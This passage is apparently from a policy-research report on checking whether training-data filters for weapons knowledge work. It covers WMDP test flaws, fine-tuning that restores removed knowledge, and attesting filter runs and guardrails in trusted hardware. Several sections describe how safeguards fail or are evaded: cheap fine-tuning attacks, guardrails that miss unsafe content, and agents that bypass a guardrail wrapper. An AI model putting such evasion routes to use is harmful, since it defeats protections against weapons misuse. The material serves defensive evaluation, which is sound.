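Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the CBRN questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of ±0.4 points on each figure, and none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop. They describe this as a 33% reduction. The calculation first subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

$$\frac{A_{\text{filtered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{unfiltered}} - A_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67 .$$

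The filtered model lost 33% of the margin over chance. That margin was small, so small errors in the scores can change this percentage a lot. If ±0.4 is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 22% to 44%.

Suppose a model has either learned the answer to a question or picks one of the four options at random. An accuracy of 33.7% then means the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers, and 30.8% means the filtered model had learned 7.7%. By this rough estimate, filtering lowered the share of answers learned by about four percentage points. Because the unfiltered model had learned so little of the subject, the result is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a frontier model.

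### Questions that models can answer unread

A model can answer many WMDP questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also showed three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the options for each of its 1,273 questions. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions (31.81%).

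Luck explains little of this. If the three models had guessed at random, there would be about 20 questions that all three got right. If they had reached the same accuracies but their correct answers had been independent of each other, there would be about 180. Memorisation is also unlikely to be the main cause, at least for Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out. The models must have used the same clues in the answer options.

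*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, describes two ways a model can choose an answer without seeing the question. In its example, the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model may use a shallow trick and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it may notice what the other items have in common, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and answer that question.

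Some WMDP-Bio questions can also be answered by anyone who knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues print one that asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. Three of the options describe things the enzyme doesn't do, so a reader who knows textbook virology can pick out the true statement, which is also the longest option, without seeing the question.

The filter's effect suggests that knowledge of biology matters on the 405 shortcut questions. The unfiltered model scored 73.33% on them and the strongly filtered one 49.14%, a drop of 24 points, compared with less than nine on the other questions. If models answered the shortcut questions purely through test-taking tricks, removing biology from their training data should have made little difference. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly concludes that a model's success with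 the options alone does not show that a question is flawed.

Even so, a right answer to a shortcut question doesn't show whether the model knew the biology or spotted the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. The "robust" version drops the 405 shortcut questions and keeps 868. Some clues remain, because by the published figures the three models would still score between 27% and 34% on it if they saw only the answer options.

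The other version is a cloze test, which never shows the model the options together. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, the tester calculates how probable the model finds that answer, adjusted for its length $|a|$ in tokens:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid q) .$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Since the model cannot compare options, it has fewer clues. Excluding 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with the option "Both A and C", left 1,076.

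### What the filtered models no longer knew

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Share of the margin over chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 42% |
| Cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | all of it |

On the cloze test the filtered model did no better than guessing, but on the multiple-choice test it kept more than half of its margin over guessing. That remaining margin could come from leftover clues in the options, from general biology that helps rule out wrong answers, or from proxy knowledge that the cloze test misses because it is too hard. A developer who published only the cloze result, without the multiple-choice result, could therefore say that the filter had removed the knowledge entirely.

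The drops are too large to be noise. O'Brien and colleagues give three slightly different robust scores for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, between 42.97% and 43.55%, so a gap of half a point is within the noise, but the filter lowered the score by 7.6 points. They also trained models with all four combinations of one-stage and two-stage filtering across the two training phases. All four scored between 33.99% and 36.75%, so the result is unlikely to come from one unlucky training run.

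The filter might also have removed exam-like documents and left the model bad at multiple-choice tests in general. To check, the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore does not explain the filtered model's lower scores.

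### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who can download a model's weights can easily alter them, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on papers from the hazardous side of WMDP for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the models substantially resisted this fine-tuning and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by methods applied after training.

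*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already has a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of fine-tuning is small in absolute terms, and expect the data to be the harder part to obtain. Text with real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect than WMDP's papers, which are harmless proxies, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

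Resistance also depends on how researchers measure recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical models needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict PubMed articles as well as unfiltered models did, thousands of times fewer than 300 million. But the models were smaller, and predicting an article well partly requires learning how such articles are phrased, which a model may do faster than learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that missing information explains the resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' models at all.

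The filter gives no protection when someone gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the hazardous side of WMDP. The questions were designed to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This matters for any model that can search the web, although the researchers note that a person with the same tool could find the text without the model.

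Circuit Breaking, a different safeguard, is applied after training and scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes a chosen topic. Filtered models with Circuit Breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. No combination of safeguards held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Testing the model and ignoring the filter

A regulator might ask why anyone should examine the filter rather than test the model. The model is what people can misuse, and testing it captures the combined effect of the filter's errors, threshold and criteria. In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues argue that even a fully jailbroken model (one whose refusals no longer work) is of little use to an attacker if it doesn't know the subject. On this view, an auditor who can show directly that the model lacks the knowledge doesn't need to read millions of documents.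 Anthropic's experiment supports this view, since anyone choosing by classifier scores alone would have picked the worse filter.

It is hard to show that a model lacks knowledge, because a low score may mean only that the tester failed to get it out. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The unfiltered model scored about 53% on all of WMDP-Bio, 43% on the robust version and 36% on the cloze version, so someone who had seen only the last figure would have underestimated what it knew. Perturbing the filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it did not work on the cloze test.

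WMDP-Bio is also only a proxy for the ability to help build a weapon. More direct tests are expensive, and a developer could hardly repeat one for every change to a filter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 527 people without specialist expertise wrote attack plans with a model's help and 67 experts evaluated them. Nobody carried out the plans, so even this study measured the quality of documents rather than the ability to cause harm.

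A low score also has many possible causes. When O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model, it scored about as low on WMDP-Bio as the filtered models, and slightly lower on the multiple-choice version. An auditor with only these scores could not have told which models had never learned the material. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' scores did not change, but Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. A model can also score low because it is weak at everything.

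How much it matters which safeguard produced the score depends on how the developer releases the model. If users can reach it only through the developer's service, the developer can keep several safeguards in place, and the regulator may care mainly about their combined effect. If anyone can download the weights, a safeguard that a few hours of harmless fine-tuning would undo is much less useful than one that survives it. In either case, the efficacy claim is about the filter, so a developer cannot support it with a score that another safeguard may have produced.

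Another reason to test the filter is that a developer can do so before training begins, by running it on labelled documents. If the result is bad, the developer only has to filter again. The developer can test the model only after paying for the training run. It makes sense to do both tests, and to treat the model's score as the stronger evidence of whether hazardous knowledge got through and the filter's recall as a clue to why.

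### What an unfiltered comparison model adds

To attribute a low score to the filter, a developer needs an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its abilities, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

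Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a viral protein, and the predictions were scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest size, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filter therefore held back more ability as the models grew, but somebody who saw only the filtered models might have concluded from their improvement that it was failing. Rathi and Radford likewise found that filtering medical text had a larger effect on larger models.

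The pairs also showed that, in the largest models, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. An average over all viruses would have hidden this, and a developer worried about a different family would have overestimated how well the filter worked on it.

The main cost is training a second model without the filter, for comparison. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 H100 hours, while filtering the data took roughly 2,900. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the comparison model would cost about $62,000. For a frontier model, a full-size comparison would double the cost of training, and the developer would have to guard the unfiltered model because it would contain the hazardous knowledge.

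Smaller pairs cost less to train, but their results may not hold for larger models. In the mutation test, the filter had a statistically significant effect only at 650 million parameters and above, so a developer who had compared only smaller models might have abandoned a filter that works. The effect on usefulness can also change with size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied ordinary quality filters, which remove junk text, and found that unfiltered data gave better results than filtered data once the models and training runs were large enough. Hazard filters remove different text, so the same reversal may not occur, but testing a small pair cannot rule it out. Training pairs at several sizes at least shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

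Maiwald and colleagues mention that a developer could get both models from one run by confining the dual-use knowledge to a small set of parameters that can be deleted. GRAM, the removable module that Anthropic tested, works this way. But comparing those two models measures the effect of deleting the module, so a developer who relies on a filter would still need one model trained with the filter and one without.

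## What attestation adds when filter quality is unknown

A developer can attest that a filter ran on the day the run finishes. Evidence that the filter works takes longer to gather, and the most direct evidence comes from a model the developer has not yet trained. A verifier may therefore know for months that the filter ran without knowing whether it works.

### The case for attesting an untested filter

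The case for attestation is that a developer might skip its filter or set it up wrongly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about guardrails, which are programs that check an AI agent's replies and actions. A negligent or malicious developer might claim to run a public guardrail but skip or alter it. Sahara AI, the company where six of the paper's seven authors work, suggests that a developer might switch a guardrail off to save money.

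A developer is more likely to skip a hazard filter by accident, or to keep useful biology in the model, than to save money, because the filter runs only once and costs less than training. Leading developers do make configuration mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Like an evaluation, a filter is an automated job whose output can look normal when a setting is wrong.

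An attested run lets a verifier rule out that the developer skipped the filter on the covered corpus. Misconfiguration is harder to rule out. An attestation of the HealthBench run would have accurately recorded the wrong setting, and only someone who knew the right setting would have noticed. The verifier of a hazard filter likewise needs a source other than the attestation for the intended threshold and blocklist.

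An attestation also records which filter the developer used, so that others can judge it later. Suppose biologists decide in 2028 that a topic previously considered harmless is dangerous, and want to know whether a filter from 2026 removed it. The developer could give them an improved version of the filter, deliberately or by mistake, but they could detect this by hashing the files they receive and comparing the result with the original measurement in the attestation.

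This works only if the developer has kept the program, the classifier's weights and the blocklist, since nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. The developer must also let somebody test them. Even then, a bad result may come too late, because the developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### The case against

A valid attestation can mislead people who take "attested" to mean "safe". GitHub, which lets programmers attest how they built their software, warns in *Artifact attestations* that attestations "are not a guarantee that an artifact is secure". Jin and colleagues give a similar warning about their own system. Yet Sahara AI promotes that system with the slogan "AI safety needs proof, not promises", which a hurried reader could easily take as promising proof that an agent is safe.

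The warnings show that people who build attestation tools expect this mistake, but not how often anyone makes it. A regulator's technical staff would probably understand the difference, while a customer who sees only a badge on a website might not.

Another objection is that a developer who must attest a filter, but may choose any, has a reason to choose a lenient one, because it removes less useful biology. A verifier can prevent this by accepting only approved filters. Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proof of a "best-practice" open-source guardrail, and they expect researchers to decide what qualifies through shared benchmarks and attempts to break the candidates. There is no agreed list of hazard filters. O'Brien and colleagues' filter is public, but they built it for biology and for an English corpus, so it could not simply become the standard for every developer.

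Critics can also object that a weak filter earns the same certificate as a strong one. The certificates do differ, because each contains its own filter's measurement, but this helps a verifier compare the filters only if someone has tested both and published the results. Otherwise the objection holds, and customers who reward both developers equally give neither a reason to build the better filter.

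"Certificate" is a generous word for a document attesting only that a filter ran. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, includes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. An attestation of an untested filter involves no criteria for how well the filter performs.

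### Two probabilities

A small calculation shows how much attestation can add. Let $p$ be the probability, as an outsider sees it, that the declared filter ran on the whole corpus. Let $q$ be the probability that the filter works if it runs, where "works" means that it keeps the model's hazardous capability below some agreed level. The filter protects anyone only if both are true, which has probability

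$$P(\text{ran and works}) = p\,q .$$

A valid attestation that covers the whole corpus and the training run raises $p$ to about 1 but does not change $q$. The table compares attestation with switching to a better filter, both for a developer that outsiders largely trust to run its filter and for one they trust much less.

| | $p = 0.9$ without attestation | $p = 0.5$ without attestation |
|---|---|---|
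| Doubtful filter ($q = 0.4$), no attestation | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Doubtful filter, attested | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Good filter ($q = 0.95$), no attestation | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Good filter, attested | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the trusted developer, attestation adds four percentage points and a better filter adds almost fifty. For the less trusted one, attestation doubles the probability, from 0.20 to 0.40, but a better filter still adds slightly more. In general, attesting a filter of quality $q$ helps more than replacing it with one of quality $q'$ when

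$$q > p\,q' .$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $q' = 0.95$, this requires $p$ to be below about 0.42. Outsiders would have to think the developer was probably lying or had made a mistake.

The gain from attestation is $q(1-p)$, so it grows with the quality of the filter. For the less trusted developer, the gain is 20 percentage points with the doubtful filter and 47.5 with the good one. Attestation therefore adds the most when people already have reason to believe the filter works. It cannot raise the probability above $q$.

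These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often developers skip filters or what share of filters work. The published results on $q$ are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that greatly reduced a model's proxy knowledge without harming its general abilities. The filter that Anthropic's researchers preferred removed about a third of their model's margin over guessing on CBRN questions, and their two-step filter removed none of it. Both were research projects, so neither shows how well commercial filters work.

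A developer can raise $q$ by building a better filter, but testing an existing filter does not raise it on average. If $q$ is 0.4 and a test could reveal the truth with certainty, outsiders would move $q$ to 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 with probability 0.6, so the average would still be 0.4. The test helps because, if the filter fails, the developer can replace it before training on its output.

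The same is true of attestation. The 0.40 figure applies to a developer who has produced a valid attestation. A developer who was asked for one and couldn't produce it deserves less trust, so its $p$ should be lower. Much of the benefit may come from the request, because a developer who knows it will have to attest the run has a strong reason to run the filter.

### Where the calculation breaks down

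Multiplying $p$ by $q$ assumes that whether a developer runs its filter is unrelated to how good the filter is. But a careless developer may both skip filters and build bad ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and they always run their filters, which work 70% of the time. The other half run theirs 80% of the time, and these filters work only 10% of the time. The averages are $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, which multiply to 0.36. But the true probability that a filter ran and works is 0.39, and making every developer attest raises it to 0.40. Attestation adds one percentage point instead of four, because most of the skipped filters would not have worked.

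Willingness to attest can also be a sign of quality. If 40% of developers have filters that work, and 80% of those developers volunteer an attestation but only 40% of the others do, then the probability that an attested filter works is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.57 ,$$

and attestation has done more than the simple calculation allows. The signal can also point the other way. Developers with weak filters may be keener to attest, because an attestation makes them look responsible without the cost of a better filter. With the two rates swapped, the probability falls to 0.25, which is lower than the 0.36 for a developer who was trusted at $p = 0.9$ and attested nothing.

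The effort of attesting is unlikely to deter developers with poor filters, since hashing a corpus takes the same time whatever the filter does. The risk of exposure might deter them, because attesting ties a developer to one particular filter, and a developer that knows its filter is poor has more to lose from a later test. This works only if the developer expects someone to run that test. If the law required every developer to attest, attesting would no longer be evidence about the filter's quality.

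The calculation also leaves out how people act on the information. Suppose a second safeguard, such as monitoring users' conversations, works half of the time, independently of the filter. Before attestation, both safeguards fail with probability $0.64 \times 0.5$, or 32%. Attestation lowers the filter's probability of failure by four points, to 60%. But if it also persuades the developer's managers that the filter is enough, and they drop the monitoring, the probability that no safeguard works rises to 60%. So the objection about misreading is serious even if few people misread the attestation, provided that those few decide which other safeguards to keep.

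### Proof-of-Guardrail

No published system both attests a hazard filter and measures the filter's quality. Jin and colleagues built the closest one, for guardrails. They wanted users to be able to check that an agent's reply had passed through a named guardrail without the developer revealing the agent's instructions.

The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its use of tools. A TEE hashes the wrapper when it starts, which gives the measurement $m$. The developer then loads the private agent, which $m$ doesn't cover. For each message $x$ from a user, the wrapper produces a reply $r$ and obtains a signed document containing $m$ and

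$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r) .$$

The wrapper's source code is public, so a user can compute the expected $m$, check that $d$ matches the conversation and verify the signature without an outside auditor. The user still has to trust the company that runs the hardware, which in this case was Amazon.

Jin and colleagues tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. They ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and also set it up as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for proof in the chat. They tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, checked examples from the ToxicChat dataset. Loki, a fact-checking tool, picked out the claims in replies to factual questions and searched the web for evidence.

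The researchers then simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. These tests show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly, but none of the tests involved an attacker who left the guardrail intact and tried to fool it.

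Protection slowed the guardrails by 28% to 30% and the agent's replies by 25% to 38%. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and a user can check the result in about 0.005 seconds. Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two ToxicChat measurements, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. The protected machine costs \$0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because everything has to fit in memory. Delays like these would matter much less for a hazard filter, which runs once, before training, when nobody is waiting for a reply.

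The guardrails themselves made many mistakes:

| Guardrail | What it had to recognise | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe content | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Non-factual replies | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual replies | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe content in ToxicChat. Going by the figures, about 23% of the test items were unsafe, compared with 13% of the items it passed as safe. The guardrail therefore helped, but each unsafe item it passed could have come with a valid proof. Unsafe content is presumably rarer in ordinary use, so the 13% doesn't apply there, although the 46% miss rate might.

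Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. The guardrail can make errors, and because it is public, a dishonest developer can also experiment with it in private until the agent's harmful replies pass. They give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while giving users false advice. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting the developer load only text prompts that cannot run as code.

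The developer of a hazard filter has less need for such tricks, because if it wants to train on a document that its filter would remove, it can declare a more lenient filter from the start. The choice of filter is therefore a bigger weakness than evasion when the text being checked is training data.

In the experiment, the wrapper sent text to a service outside the TEE, which ran Llama Guard and returned the result. The attestation therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard, but not the classifier itself. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and let users decide whether to trust outside services. A developer could attest a hazard filter that contains a neural network in the same way, but a verifier would then have to trust whoever ran the classifier.

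### How auditors separate design from operation

Financial auditors have long treated whether a procedure would work and whether it is being followed as two questions. A company's internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as a rule that two managers must approve any payment above \$10,000. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing these controls. Under its *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor tests the design of a control by determining whether it would prevent or detect serious errors if staff operated it as prescribed. The auditor separately tests whether the control is operating as designed.

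The payment rule can fail either test. If managers often pay without a second signature, its operation is deficient. If everyone obeys the rule but a clerk can avoid it by splitting a payment of \$12,000 into two of \$6,000, its design is deficient. The PCAOB defines a design deficiency as one where the control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A hazard filter that runs as designed but misses half of the dangerous papers fits that definition. In the earlier notation, $p$ is about operation and $q$ is about design.

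The PCAOB also ranks the evidence an auditor can gather. From weakest to strongest, the auditor can ask staff, watch them work, inspect documents or perform the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. By this ranking, a model card's statement about filtering is the weakest kind of evidence, because it is only the developer's own answer. An attestation resembles a document that the developer could not have forged. Rerunning a public filter on a public corpus amounts to performing the control again.

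An auditor can't skip testing a control just because the accounts look clean. According to the PCAOB, the absence of errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control is effective, though it can inform how much testing to do. Likewise, a model's low score on a hazardous-knowledge test doesn't establish that its training-data filter works.

Auditors can usually evaluate the design of an accounting control by questioning staff, watching operations and reading documents. A careful reader can spot the split-payment problem by thinking about the rule. But nobody can find out which papers a classifier will miss by reading its weights, so evaluating a hazard filter's design requires measurement. Establishing that the filter ran was already the easier half of the audit, and attestation makes it easier than in accounting, because a program does the work instead of staff and an attestation can cover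 the whole run.

Auditors also use a recognised framework of what controls should achieve, and if the company restricts what they can examine, they must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. An assessor who receives only an attestation of a filter could similarly confirm that the filter ran and expressly decline to give an opinion on whether it works.

### What software provenance protects

A build system turns source code into the program that people install. A provenance record is signed evidence of which source code and build steps produced the program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for such records, with levels that require increasingly strong protection against tampering.

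Provenance preserves the value of a review. If someone alters a program after a security team has checked its source code, even a thorough review no longer covers what people are running. SLSA's documentation gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company. Attackers compromised its build system so that it added malicious behaviour during each build, which reading the original source code would not have revealed. The documentation also lists The Great Suspender, a program that an attacker published without building it from its supposed source code. Provenance would have identified the real source and let users detect the switch.

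These examples support the claim that an attestation lets people judge a filter later, but they also show that someone still has to judge it. SLSA's documentation states that the specification does not cover whether programmers followed secure coding practices or whether an organisation deliberately produces malicious software. SpySheriff was malicious software sold as protection against spyware. A perfect provenance record would have confirmed that its makers had built it as they intended. SLSA's developers think provenance could help expose such a product if its source code were public, but they offer no solution for closed-source software.

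Provenance for open-source software is useful partly because thousands of strangers can read the code it points to. Commercial hazard filters are closed, so an attestation for one points to code that only the developer and perhaps a few approved reviewers have seen. The benefit that SLSA describes therefore depends on those reviewers reading the code carefully.

### What developers disclose now

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. They assessed five summaries, mostly of open-source models, and judged that all but the one for Microsoft's Phi met the Act's requirements.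 OpenAI has since published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September 2026.

The template has questions about how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal content, but none about weapons-related knowledge. It also has an optional field for other information, where OpenAI entered "N/A". Most of the biology that a hazard filter targets is legal to publish, so a developer can complete the template properly without disclosing whether it has a hazard filter.

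OpenAI states in the summary that it applied "safety filtering" to public datasets before training. For illegal content, it describes measures that "may include" keyword rules, matching against the hashes of known files, and classifiers, without committing to any of them. In the training data section of the same model's system card, OpenAI writes that its data passed through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information", and does not mention weapons. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits changes to the pretraining data with helping to make Astra better aligned, but this concerns the model's behavior rather than its knowledge of weapons.

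The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is more informative. It covers Apertus 1.5, an open model trained on about 17 trillion tokens of text. The institute names the classifier it used to remove toxic documents, links to the classifier's training data and lists the model's training datasets. It has published its code for preparing the text used in version 1 and promises the code for version 1.5. Outsiders should eventually be able to rerun the filter, which would check the claim that it ran without requiring special hardware. But toxicity here means abusive language and similar content, and the summary contains no recall figure or mention of a filter for weapons knowledge.

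The table sorts these statements, along with OpenAI's 2025 statement about its gpt-oss models, which Fortune quoted.

| Statement | Type of claim | About weapons knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss: OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o | Execution | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI applied "safety filtering" | Execution, with the filter unnamed | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra: measures against illegal content "may include" classifiers | Neither | No |
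| GPT-6 Astra: changes to the pretraining data helped alignment | Neither, for a hazard filter | No |
| Apertus 1.5: a named classifier removed toxic documents | Execution, with a named filter | No |
| Apertus 1.5: quality filters also help reduce problematic content | Efficacy, without figures | No |

Only the gpt-oss statement is clearly about a hazard filter, and it is an execution claim. The one efficacy claim concerns filters that the Swiss institute built for another purpose. So when a developer makes an execution claim about a hazard filter in these documents, outsiders have to guess both $p$ and $q$.

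Safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage serious risks, could require evidence that a filter works. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the EU's code of practice. It lists training-data filtering as a possible safety measure and separately has the developer evaluate how well its measures reduce the risk. A developer who adopted both parts would have to give the public, or at least its regulator, some evidence that its filter works. However, METR wrote the template for a hypothetical company, so it is not evidence of what any real developer does.

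No AI developer is known to have published an attestation of a hazard-filtering run. The two EU summaries and the training-data section of Astra's system card do not contain one. A developer may have shown one privately to a customer or a government. Publishing one would be unusual. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely tie claims about training cryptographically to the models and datasets those claims describe.

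Tan and colleagues propose that organisations automatically check such claims before accepting a model or dataset from outside. If the evidence is missing or too weak, the organisation would quarantine the item until its supplier provides more. This would give suppliers a practical reason to attest, but Tan and colleagues make the proposal in a position paper and have not yet tested it. Their list of training claims covers the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of a run. It does not include how well a filter performed, so a supplier with a weak hazard filter could provide everything on the list.

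## Combining attestation with tests on held-out hazardous data

One attestation can record how many hazardous documents a filter removed in a test, and another can record that a filter processed a training corpus. If both contain the same cryptographic measurement of the filter, the verifier knows that the developer didn't get a good score with one filter and then run a different one on the corpus.

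No published scheme appears to combine attestation with held-out tests for hazard filters, so the procedure below is built from existing parts. The custodian is whoever holds the sealed set, which is held-out hazardous data that the developer has never seen.

1. The custodian publishes a commitment $c_T$ to the sealed set, along with the recall that a filter must reach. After that, the custodian cannot swap documents or move the pass mark to suit the result.
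2. The developer puts the filter's code, blocklist, classifier weights and threshold into one package and publishes the package's measurement, $m_F$. Any later change to one of them changes $m_F$.
3. The developer and the custodian encrypt the package and the sealed set and send them to a TEE. The TEE runs the filter on the $n$ sealed documents, counts the $k$ that it removes, and signs both numbers together with $m_F$ and $c_T$. It releases nothing else, so neither side sees the other's secret and neither can invent the score.
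4. The custodian plants harmless stand-ins in the raw corpus without telling the developer which documents they are. The developer then publishes a commitment $c_{\text{in}}$ to the corpus. Stand-ins can expose a part of the corpus that the filter skipped.
5. A TEE on the developer's machines runs the package on the corpus and signs $m_F$, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$. It stops if the package's measurement differs from the tested one.
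6. Once $c_{\text{out}}$ is public, the custodian picks a random sample of the retained documents and experts read it. They may find kinds of hazardous text that the sealed set lacks.

The verifier ends up with two quotes,

$$Q_{\text{test}} = \mathrm{Sign}(m_F, c_T, n, k), \qquad Q_{\text{run}} = \mathrm{Sign}(m_F, c_{\text{in}}, c_{\text{out}}),$$

and should reject the claim unless $m_F$ is the same in both and $k$ out of $n$ is enough to support the required recall.

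Here $m_F$ can't be the measurement of the whole virtual machine. The test needs a program that counts removals, and the corpus run needs one that fetches documents from disk, so the two machine images will differ even when the filter is identical. The simplest solution is to make both programs public, approve their measurements as reference values, and have each program hash the filter package when loading it.

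### What depends on the order

If the developer could declare its filter after seeing the scores, it could test ten versions and declare only the best one. Publishing $m_F$ beforehand, in a log that also lists every test, lets the verifier see how many attempts came before the successful one.

The test can come before or after the corpus run, because the two measurements can be compared either way. But a developer who filters first and then fails the test has to repeat the whole run, and if it has already trained a model on the output, it has a strong reason to argue that the score was good enough.

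The stand-ins have to be added before the developer commits to the corpus. Adding them later would change $c_{\text{in}}$, and the filter might never process them. The experts' sample has to be drawn after the developer commits to the output, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could clean only those documents, leaving the sample unrepresentative of the rest of the corpus.

### Attestable Audits

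Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of the third step, although they designed it to test language models. It addresses the case where a company won't share its model's weights, an auditor won't share its benchmark, and the public wants a score it can trust.

The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, a TEE compresses the model by storing its weights at lower precision and signs the hashes of the full and compressed versions, so that nobody can pass off a different model as the compressed one. In the second, the audit, a fresh TEE generates a key pair and attests to it. The company and the auditor each check this attestation and use the public key to encrypt the model and the benchmark. The TEE decrypts both, runs the auditor's code in a sandbox and publishes one aggregate score in a public log, with the hashes of the model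 and the benchmark. In the third, users can chat with the model through a TEE that first fetches the log entries and shuts down if the loaded model's hash doesn't match the audited model's.

A test of a hazard filter would use the filter package in place of the model, the sealed set in place of the benchmark, and recall as the score. The shutdown rule in the chat stage is the same check as the one in the fifth step above.

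Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit's attestation as binding the model and benchmark to the result, but their pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function. The signed data should also include the score, or someone could publish a different score alongside a genuine signature.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The evaluation used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising news and ToxicChat for toxic replies. Nitro offered no protected GPU, so everything ran on CPU cores.

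| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

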